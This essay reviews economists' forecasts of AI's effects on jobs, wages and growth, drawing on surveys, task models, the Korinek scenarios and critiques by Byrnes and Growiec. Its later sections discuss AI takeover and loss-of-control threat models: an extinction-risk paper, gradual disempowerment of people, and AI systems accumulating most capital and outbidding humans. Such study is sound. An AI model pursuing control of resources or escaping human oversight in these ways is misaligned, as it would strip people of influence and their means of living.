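Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Much of the expected decline has causes other than AI, such as an aging population. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecasts under rapid and slow progress and attribute a loss of about 10 million jobs to AI.

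These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. The median economist also expects unemployment of 6% and a labor share of 45%. Labor is far from obsolete in that economy, since most adults still work or look for work and wages are nearly half of income. Growth is also far below the 27% a year in Trammell and Korinek's example of full automation.

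The economists were very uncertain about their forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that, under rapid AI progress, the economists' typical 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. The combined individual forecasts implied about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, so economists as a group take a large fall in human work more seriously than their median forecast suggests.

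### Disagreement about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the sources of variance in the economists' forecasts. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.2%.

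Beliefs about AI progress mattered so little because the economists' growth forecasts differed by less than a percentage point between moderate and rapid progress. Their median forecast for the five years to 2030 was 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Someone who accepted both figures and moved 40 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress would raise expected growth by only about 0.3 points. To forecast an economic transformation, they would have to expect rapid progress to have a much larger effect on growth.

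The method probably understates disagreement about the technology. Two people who assume rapid progress may still imagine different machines, because the scenario has no upper limit and combines software with robots. The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are ambiguous but think this matters little, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they understood the descriptions similarly.

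Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than these respondents did but made nearly the same economic forecasts. This supports the conclusion that many economists expect very capable AI but doubt it would transform the economy.

### Caution or old patterns

The forecasts may reflect economists' well-founded caution about how quickly AI will be adopted. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Companies have to reorganize their work around a new technology, and power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Some respondents also expected trade wars, an aging population or political unrest to offset part of the gain from AI.

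An economist's training can't be the only reason for expecting moderate effects. The superforecasters are experts in forecasting rather than economics, but their growth forecast for 2050 was only half a percentage point higher than the economists'. Even the AI experts' median forecast was far below the growth rates in models of full automation.

The other reading is that the respondents relied on historical patterns that don't fit this case. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when machines with these abilities would have been available for twenty years. The respondents themselves expected that, if progress was rapid, people would use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050, compared with about 3% in 2024.

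Their forecasts for office work are also hard to reconcile with the scenario. Business and analytical jobs made up 20.4% of the labor force in 2025, and the median economist expected about the same share in 2050 under rapid progress. Yet in that scenario AI outperforms every freelance programmer and can manage a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. People could keep these jobs if customers preferred humans or the law required them, but a forecast of almost no change in 25 years looks more like an extrapolation than a consequence of the scenario.

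The economists' preferred policy also fits the historical pattern. About 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining helps only if employers will pay enough for other work. However, the policy questions did not specify a scenario, and several economists doubted that labor market policies could keep up with rapid progress.

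Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data shown prominently on the survey's screens. This could also have affected the superforecasters and AI experts, so the similarity of their answers is weaker evidence for caution. On balance, the cautious reading explains the forecasts for 2030 well, but it explains those for 2050 only if there is a further reason to think that important bottlenecks would remain after two decades with machines that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

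### Acemoglu's estimate of small gains

The best-known estimate of small gains from AI comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years. The estimate was low because most tasks exposed to AI at the time had little economic value, or AI could not yet do them reliably.

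The method adds up the cost savings from AI, weighting each by the share of total spending that goes to the task. This relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that in an efficient economy a small cost saving raises overall productivity in proportion to that share. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same approach as an approximation:

productivity gain ≈ labor share × tasks AI affects × how often people use AI for them × gain per use

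In the most modest of the three scenarios for 2030, AI affects 20% of the work people do, people use it for those tasks 20% of the time, and it yields about 35% more output for the same cost, or 0.30 in logarithms. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7%. This happens to equal Acemoglu's ten-year figure, but the scenario reaches it sooner.

The formula can produce large results. If AI affects 50% of tasks, people use it 60% of the time and the gain is 0.80, the answer is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14%. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a calculation about the AI of 2024 and its near-term uses. His disagreement with optimists here is largely about the technology, as Cunningham argued. The approximation becomes less reliable as the changes get larger, so Korinek and colleagues use exact solutions for their main results.

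### The September 2026 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They present the scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them.

The task model divides occupations into two groups. The cognitive group, which includes management, professional, sales and office work, employs 62% of workers. AI can affect only this group's tasks, either by doing them (automation) or by helping a worker do them (augmentation). The other group includes construction workers, electricians and cleaners. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in both groups, but changing occupation is difficult, so unemployment rises while they search.

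Tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, so when AI makes cognitive tasks cheaper and total output rises, demand for non-cognitive work rises too. Automation also increases demand for computers and other capital. Because investors can't supply this capital instantly, its owners earn a higher return and keep part of the gain that would otherwise go to wages.

The table gives the assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Results labeled "change" are relative to an economy without AI, which grows by 2% a year with a labor share of 60%.

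| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change in GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
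| Change in cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Change in other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI takes part in less than half of cognitive work by 2030, and it does only about 43% outright. It does no physical work, because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The scenario therefore describes partial automation. The wages of electricians and cleaners rise by a third because their work has become a bottleneck, as the Baumol argument predicts.

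The economists' forecasts in the survey nevertheless look cautious next to the scenarios. In the substantial scenario, growth averages about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, even though AI takes part in only a fifth of cognitive work and robots don't contribute. The median economist forecast 3.3% for those years under rapid progress. To justify the lower forecast, an economist has to expect very capable AI to spread slowly, or each use of it to save less than the scenario assumes.

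The wage results depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital. In the main version, the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in its rental price, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. If the capital stock rises by only 1%, the average wage is 9.2% lower. If investors can supply any amount at the old price, workers receive the whole productivity gain and the average wage is 30% higher.

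How quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario, their wages would fall by 42% if they could adjust immediately, but only 2.6% of the group would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of the group would be unemployed. The moderate wage decline in the table therefore does not mean that cognitive work has kept most of its value.

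Some omissions make the results too optimistic and others make them too pessimistic. Korinek and colleagues leave out falling consumer demand, so the slump that Imas describes can't occur in their model. They also assume that a displaced worker who enters a new occupation immediately earns as much as experienced workers there. In the pessimistic direction, they leave out some ways in which AI could speed up its own development, and research adds less than 1% to labor productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects it to become clear within the next year or two how fast AI is improving and spreading, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

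### Stable labor income with a falling labor share

Total labor income barely changes in the extreme scenario, although labor's share of income falls by a quarter. Suppose the economy would have produced 100 units in 2030 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. With AI it produces 132 units, and workers receive 45% of that, or about 59. Owners receive about 73, so they get practically the whole increase.

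Within that total, cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31%, while the pay of all other workers rises by almost the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The economy's gain is nearly three times that loss, but they note that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

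In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), the economist and blogger Alex Tabarrok uses the result to argue that AI may require less redistribution than people fear. He extended the three scenarios to ten years using Korinek and colleagues' code, and found that workers as a group needed a transfer only in the modest scenario, where output grows too little to make up for the falling labor share.

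Tabarrok also thinks the 9% figure overstates how hard adjustment would be. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead, so fewer people would have to change occupation. Governments could also replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. If workers receive 45% of income and pay about 45% of a consumption tax, they gain 55 cents for each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption. Moving taxes worth 5% of GDP would give them 2.75% of GDP without raising total revenue.

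Surveyed economists' forecasts for 2050 imply that faster AI progress could raise total labor income even if it moderately lowered labor's share of GDP. The economists expect a labor share of 50%, or 45% if progress is rapid. But they also expect GDP to be about 25% larger under rapid progress, which would make total labor income about an eighth higher (0.45 × 1.25 / 0.50).

The argument that AI's gains could compensate the workers who lose income is less convincing if AI spreads widely but saves little on each task, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which capital is slow to adjust, AI automates most of the tasks it takes part in, and no new tasks appear. GDP rises by 7.2%, but labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the total gain.

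Tabarrok's ten-year extension also keeps the assumption that AI can't do physical work, although capable robots are much more likely within ten years than within four. Without that assumption, pay could fall too in the occupations whose gains offset cognitive workers' losses. The tax shift would become less useful. If wages fell to 5% of GDP, a 30% tax on them would raise only 1.5% of GDP. Abolishing it would provide little relief, so most people would depend on transfers or their own capital.

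### The call for urgent preparation

Someone could accept the survey's moderate median forecasts and still sign "We Must Act Now", the July 2026 statement by economists and AI researchers. Under rapid progress, there is a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation falls below 45%, and governments prepare for many disasters less likely than that. The chance is still about 2% after accounting for the low probability of rapid progress.

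The statement expresses concern about large-scale job displacement but leaves open whether displaced people would eventually find other work that paid enough to live on. Economists who expect retraining to solve the problem and economists who expect human work to lose its value can therefore both agree with the statement, as long as they think governments should start preparing now.

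## Professional habit and publishing incentives

Economists' moderate forecasts for very capable AI could reflect their arguments or their training. Steven Byrnes blamed their training in August 2025, arguing that economics courses teach concepts that work well for most purposes but make people worse at thinking about AGI. Other critics blame career incentives, since an economist who writes about an economy without workers may struggle to publish and may look foolish to colleagues.

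### What Byrnes thinks economics courses teach

Byrnes begins with the words "labor" and "capital", which on the surface only separate human beings from everything else. Economists attach many other assumptions to them. They assume that workers learn new jobs, start companies and decide what to do next, and that no factory can produce more of them. They also assume that machines do what their owners use them for and that factories can make as many as customers will buy. Byrnes defines AGI as a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that could found a company or learn a trade. Factories could produce it like a machine, but it would act like a worker. Someone who classifies it as capital will picture something like an injection-molding machine.

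Kulveit notes in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that the distinction between labor and capital has failed before, because it is unclear which of the two slaves count as in a slave economy. Some economists see the same problem with AI. Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes criticizes, has written that AI is partly an increase in labor, partly an increase in capital and partly a gain in productivity, but that none of these describes it well.

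Byrnes also thinks that economists expect every market to reach an equilibrium price. He argues that the market for AGI would not, because of the race he describes in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* between new uses for AI workers and new factories to build them. He compares AGI to a cyanobacterium, which can copy itself in a day using little more than sunlight and common materials.

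This conclusion goes too far, because a market can be in equilibrium while it grows. Suppose a robot takes 100 units of goods to build and produces 50 units a year after upkeep, and its owners spend all of this output on more robots. The number of robots then grows by 50% a year. The price stays at 100 units as long as a robot still takes 100 units to build, and every robot is sold. Models by Trammell and Korinek and by Restrepo describe roughly this kind of growth with ordinary economic tools.

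Byrnes is more convincing on how economists react to such growth rates. They have learned from experience that the world economy does not grow by more than 100% a year. He suspects that many therefore treat a forecast of such growth as proof that AGI is an incoherent idea, when they could equally treat AGI as a reason to doubt that the limit will hold.

He objects to economists using GDP as a measure of change in general. To calculate its growth, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose AI doubles the output of some product every year while its price halves, so people keep spending 1% of their income on it. After ten years people have about a thousand times as much of it, but GDP is only about 8% higher than it would have been. Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", and that new goods can reverse the usual relationship between people's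 wealth and the consumption they would give up for safety.

A technology that transformed many industries at once would still show up in GDP. The larger problem for labor obsolescence is that GDP can grow rapidly while wages collapse, as in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, so growth forecasts can't be used to predict wages.

Byrnes considers his last point the most important. Economics teachers prove that two parties do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but they say little about a third option, in which the stronger party kills the weaker one and takes its property. Economists usually exclude this option by assuming that property rights hold.

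Byrnes relies on conversations with economists and public statements by prominent ones. This evidence shows that some economists overlook AGI, but not that their training is the cause. He does not compare students' views before and after they took economics, which would test this. Plenty of computer scientists and neuroscientists also overlook AGI, and Byrnes accepts that economists are no more to blame than they are.

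One economist who agrees with him suggests that the profession might be especially prone to the mistake because of its history. For two hundred years, economists rightly told a fearful public that machines lead to better jobs. They took pride in being right, and over time they came to treat a pattern in the data as a law. This plausibly explains why the lump-of-labor fallacy comes up so quickly in debates about AGI, but it is only one insider's impression.

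### Hardware and software

Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, shares Byrnes's dissatisfaction with "labor" and "capital" and has proposed a different division. As Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, explain, all production needs a physical action and a set of instructions for it. Hardware performs the action and includes human muscle, machines and compute. Software provides the instructions and includes human thinking as well as computer programs. Output is then

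Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is software. A machine can replace muscle, which Growiec calls mechanization, and a program can replace thinking, which he calls automation. But no amount of hardware makes up for missing instructions, or the reverse.

A hypothetical economy that only delivers goods illustrates the difference. It needs trucks and a person or program to drive them. Economists usually class both trucks and self-driving systems as capital, whereas Growiec classes trucks as hardware and driving as software, whether a person or a program does it. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between trucks and driving, with equal weights, and one unit of human driving throughout.

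| Trucks | AI driving | Output | Drivers' pay | Drivers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 99 | 18.2 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of trucks tenfold more than triples drivers' pay. Adding self-driving systems then lowers pay to its original level, and eventually to almost nothing. An economist who counted trucks and self-driving systems together as "capital" would see capital grow at every step. The theorem that more capital never lowers wages does not apply here because it allows for only one kind of capital.

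Human thinking and computer programs still complement each other because some mental tasks need a person. Growiec expects this to end once AI can do all the essential mental tasks. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for general readers, he predicts that people would then find work only where they cost less than AI, and that the labor share would fall toward zero. Growth could rise to the rate at which compute accumulates, which he and a co-author elsewhere estimate at 20% to 30% a year.

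The division between capital and labor is useful, but economists can reach similar conclusions without it. Restrepo treats compute as a separate input, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model lets machines take over work that people used to do. The division therefore does not prevent economists from modelling full automation, but those who start from it have to add something to the model before machines can replace people altogether.

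### Seven rejections and two referees

Growiec has also described his attempt to publish a paper on AI and extinction, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI could do all work and run the economy, which might bring enormous wealth or human extinction. They ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction. The planner would pay a lot even when the risk is low, and might refuse to develop such AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. However, the planner may accept the risk if extra wealth keeps adding to people's welfare without limit.

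Growiec says conference audiences received the paper well, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal for the interdisciplinary study of the future, which replied that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal then sent the paper to two referees, and both gave negative reviews.

The referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec answered that this was unavoidable, since nobody can collect data on past extinctions caused by AI, and that the argument works for a wide range of probabilities. This is a good answer. One referee also found the definitions of AI alignment (making an AI system's goals compatible with human flourishing) too abstract to put into practice. Growiec replied that nobody has solved alignment yet, so there are no practical steps to describe.

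The same referee thought it too absolute to assume that people could never regain control after AI took over. Growiec answered with a joke about action heroes, but the objection was fair. The April 2026 version of the paper gives a proper reason: AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's.

The rejections delayed the paper's publication but did not prevent it. Growiec lists it as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, a specialized journal. Other economists had read it before then, including Charles Jones, who cited the working paper in his chapter for the NBER volume on transformative AI.

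This history is weak evidence of how journals treat papers on labor. The referees' complaints, as Growiec reports them, were about extinction and loss of control, not about machines doing all the work. His earlier article on growth and full automation, *Industry 4.0* (Growiec 2023), was much easier to publish. The journal accepted it five months after he submitted it, although this was his own university's journal. Another journal even published his paper on extinction, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024). Journals also reject many papers on ordinary topics, so eight failed submissions by one pair of authors do not establish a bias.

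A researcher who replied to Growiec reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections. The same researcher had found it even harder to publish on how people could survive a nuclear winter. If that experience is typical, editors may be more uncomfortable with catastrophes than with automation.

In comments posted online, Growiec writes that referees hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to play it safe, so small changes to an accepted model are much easier to publish. A young economist who needs publications to get a permanent job therefore has good reason to write the next paper on partial automation. Growiec adds that journals favor empirical work, which in this field is always out of date because people are using newer AI models by the time a study appears.

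Becker similarly considers studies of "yesterday's AI" a low priority and tells economists that the risk of looking like a crank is worth taking. He says he knows tenured professors in leading departments who privately agree that economists should do more. If there are many of them, the published record makes economists look more dismissive than they are. Becker also says that many of the most influential people in the economics of AI have left academia or never entered it, which makes the shortage inside universities worse.

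### Reasons that have nothing to do with habit

Economists may neglect full automation simply because they have little reliable to say about it. No economy has ever run without workers, so there is no data on wages, prices or unemployment under those conditions. Wages rise in some models and collapse in others, depending on whether land is scarce, how fast investors build machines and which parameters stay fixed. A referee who receives one paper of each kind has no data for choosing between them, so the field could produce hundreds of papers without settling the question.

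This is a strong reason for modesty but a weaker reason to avoid the subject. Theory can show which conditions matter, and economists can then measure some of them, such as the price of compute, the cost of robots, and how much customers will pay for service from a human. Economists know to look at land's share of income because theorists showed that it could determine whether wages fall.

Economists can also point out that they are not AI experts, and that scholars in many fields doubt that AGI will come soon. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind quotes eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. Byrnes objects to economists who treat it as obvious that AGI won't come, or who never consider the possibility, but not to those who say they don't expect it. He also notes that people routinely plan for the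 climate of 2050 or 2100, so even someone who expected AGI in fifty years would have reason to study it now. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed were about as optimistic about AI progress as the AI experts, so doubt about the technology does not explain their moderate forecasts.

Another defence is that economics studies how people use scarce resources, so it would have nothing to study if AI made everything plentiful or killed everyone. But many outcomes lie between these extremes. Full automation would make labor plentiful, while land, energy and compute could remain scarce. Ownership of those resources would then matter more than it does today, and economists have long studied ownership, taxation and inheritance.

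The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart in June 2025 that shows how far mainstream economists will go in considering extreme outcomes from AI. The chart, in Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plots American GDP per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year, and extends it to 2050 along several paths. On one path, machines learn to produce everything and GDP per person shoots upward. On another, they exterminate humanity and it drops to zero. Wynne and Derr labelled both paths hypothetical and saw little empirical evidence for giving either much weight.

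Wynne and Derr's preferred path adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which would leave GDP per person only a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. They took this figure from the lowest in a range of estimates by Goldman Sachs economists, whose median was 1.5 points. Over ten years, 0.3 points add up to about 3% of output and 1.5 points to about 16%. Wynne and Derr do not explain why the lowest figure is the most reasonable.

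In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey mocked the chart because no model or regression lies behind the two extreme lines. Richey is right about that, so the chart is limited evidence of economists' engagement. It shows that two economists at a central bank were willing to mention the extremes in public. They did not analyze what either would mean for wages, although economists had already published models that could have helped.

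### Telling habit from a reasoned objection

An economist who has thought hard about full automation may write the same paper about partial automation as one who has never considered it. How each handles assumptions can help readers tell them apart.

Economists who have a reason for setting full automation aside should be able to state it. Byrnes complains that Acemoglu's estimate of small gains depends on AI making no great leap beyond today's language models within ten years, and that Acemoglu never states this assumption prominently. Such models did not exist ten years earlier. Acemoglu may be right, but readers need to know that his assumption is a forecast about technology, not a result from economics.

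Kulveit illustrates the risk of unstated assumptions with a conclusion that depends on ten of them, each with a 60% chance of being right. If they are independent, the probability that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The example exaggerates the problem for most models, because assumptions are often related and many can fail without changing the result. One reader asked Kulveit for models whose conclusions would change if AI systems were consumers too, and suggested that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labor share would still hold. That seems right, but a forecast of what people will get to consume could change a great deal.

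Specialists mostly state their assumptions. Growiec and Prettner say they assume enough energy for growth to continue, and Korinek and colleagues explicitly exclude rapid advances in robotics from the scenarios they published in September 2026. Kulveit names Korinek as an economist who avoids the usual mistakes. Economists writing about AI in general more often leave their assumptions unstated. Growiec observes that many of them take for granted that AI will always remain a tool under human control.

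Economists who hold a position for good reasons should qualify it when an assumption behind it fails, as Restrepo does when he acknowledges that his guarantee about wages weakens if land or energy is scarce. The blog post that used Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model of partial automation to argue that the labor share is unlikely to collapse made no such qualification for complete automation. Similarly, in the driving example, someone who still expects "more capital" to raise drivers' pay once trucks can drive themselves is relying on habit.

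Economists publish and cite models of full automation, which is some evidence against the idea that the profession rejects them out of habit. But these models are rarely the main subject of an article in a leading journal, and much of this work reached print with the help of an invitation or a well-known economist's reputation. The NBER commissioned its 2025 volume, and Growiec credits Charles Jones's reputation with getting a warning about extinction into a top journal. Public lectures are another outlet. The Economic Society of Australia helped to organize one of them, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

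These cases show that the subject isn't taboo, but they don't show how an unknown economist with an equally good paper would fare. Journals could find out by comparing their rejection rates for papers on full and partial automation, but nobody seems to have done so. The evidence that incentives matter is mainly testimony from people who have tried to publish.

Economists have taken full automation more seriously as AI has improved. Susskind reports that their skepticism about it has weakened significantly since 2017. Restrepo treated it as a limiting case in his 2018 article with Acemoglu, then made it the subject of his 2025 chapter. Many economists also signed the July 2026 call for urgent preparation. Most of the change concerns whether machines capable of full automation will be built. Opinions about their effects seem to have changed less, judging by the moderate forecasts in the survey.

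*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), shows both tendencies. Barr described a possible "jobless boom" in which AI and robots spread so fast that a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Few central bankers would have said this in public ten years earlier. But his main forecast was a painful, fairly short disruption, followed by new jobs and rising real wages. He based it on the history of earlier technologies and on studies that had found little effect on total employment so far.

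Those studies can only weakly favor one outcome over the other, since total employment could look healthy on the way to either. Barr acknowledged that the early evidence doesn't rule out the extreme case and promised to watch for changes, but he did not say what would change his mind. One candidate is a fall in pay for both office and manual work while output accelerates. The models of partial automation predict that pay for at least some human work will rise as long as displaced office workers can still find valuable manual work.

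## Political power, which the models take as given

Models of full automation try to predict wages and growth, but they take political power as given. Governments and companies now depend on people who could stop working, refuse to pay taxes or disobey orders. Critics say economists rarely ask how much influence ordinary people would keep once nobody in power needed them, or whether they could keep any income other than wages without that influence.

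### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy and the state, without the sudden takeover found in many accounts of AI risk and without anyone, human or artificial, planning it. The paper distinguishes the influence people use deliberately, as when they boycott a company or choose what to buy, from the influence they have because they are needed. A company has to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a government that relies on a productive population has a reason to provide schools, roads and courts. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

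Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies mostly produce what people want. People who lose their wages to AI lose this influence over production, unless a government intervenes. Unions lose their leverage if machines can keep production going during a strike. Managers who worry about this can do little alone, since a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to faster rivals.

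Governments need people to enforce their rule as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers and police come from the population, and they can refuse to shoot fellow citizens or can stand aside while others overthrow a ruler. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. AI-operated surveillance and weapons would weaken this check, while taxes on AI companies would make citizens' earnings less important to the state. People might keep the right to vote, but elections change little unless officials, judges and police carry out the results.

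Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI systems write and recommend much of what people read, harmful ideas could last longer, and people could find it harder to agree on what to defend.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to protect workers through the state, because companies can influence it too. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would leave them with more money to spend on influence.

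A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

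The loss of leverage follows almost directly from the assumption that AI can replace workers, soldiers and officials, but what governments would do next is much less certain. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who will never work again, partly out of habit, law and sympathy, so people might keep their protection long after losing their leverage. Voters could also use that time to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction that interrupts it. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

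### States that live on oil

Some governments already get by without most of their citizens' work. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces research on these governments to a 1970 essay about Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy defined rentier states as those that receive large payments from abroad, especially for oil. Their governments can grow without taxing citizens and can afford to bribe some groups and coerce others. Later writers summed up the argument as "no representation without taxation".

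Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and some skilled workers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace all of these people and would not run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of government revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. If taxes on AI companies supplied a similar share, governments would have much less financial reason to invest in people.

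Research on oil states supports part of this argument. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a democracy. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that oil makes democracy less likely. Ross reports that undemocratic and violent countries attract less oil exploration, so the correlation may understate oil's effect rather than exaggerate it.

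Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes them more stable, and others find no such benefit. Smith and Waldner doubt that the general pattern exists. They attribute most of it to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which may have survived as independent states only because they had oil. Elsewhere, Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing plenty of oil, and oil money arguably helped sustain democracy in Venezuela for decades.

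Authoritarian oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar amounts from oil and other resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

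Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide more welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers, for example, used oil money to win over the population when they faced an organized rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Across many countries, oil-rich governments provided more welfare after the rise of movements that aimed to take over the central government. Secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in these countries than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country.

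Norway is a more encouraging example. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, but the country was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that existing democracies could survive an AI boom if their institutions were still working when it began. Oman is less reassuring because its people benefited by being able to threaten their rulers, and Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments detect and suppress such threats.

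The comparison with oil states is imperfect because they earn much of their money from foreign buyers, whereas AI companies would earn much of theirs at home. A government that depended on taxes from these companies would have to keep their owners satisfied. The exchange of taxes for representation might then continue, but with far fewer taxpayers.

### Owners, police and governments in the models

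In a 2026 essay on economics after AGI, Kulveit challenges economists to say whether AI systems own capital in their models and what system of government goes with the economy they describe. In most models, the answers to such questions are only assumptions.

Economists usually assume that everyone keeps what they own. Kulveit points out that ownership is often just a row in a database, which is worth something only if a state is able and willing to enforce it. Colonial, communist and other despotic governments seized a great deal of property even without AI.

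In Restrepo's model, full automation could change who enforces ownership without affecting the results. His examples of bottleneck work, which compute eventually takes over, include policing and national security, so the forces that protect property would be largely machines. But every owner in the model receives the full market return, and the model has no variable for who commands the police.

Many models also treat redistribution as something a government can simply choose. Knowing that the economy could afford a transfer is useful, but the government must also want to make it and be able to collect the tax to pay for it.

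Most models also allow only people to own and consume. Kulveit argues that if AI systems controlled wealth and had goals of their own, their spending would count as consumption too. Part of the economy could then grow by serving them. The law treats AI systems as property, but Kulveit and colleagues think some could effectively own themselves. They cite a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about automated companies that form a self-sufficient part of the economy.

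AI systems that started with a small share of capital could end up controlling most of it. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, AI systems control the other 10%, and capital earns 30% a year. People spend half of their income, so their capital grows by 15% a year, while AI systems reinvest everything. After twenty years people own 44% of the capital, and after forty years only 6%. By then they are also about 270 times as rich as at the start, so the outcome would look like an enormous success in a model that tracked only human consumption. Whoever controlled the other 94% would decide most of what the economy produced and could outbid people for land.

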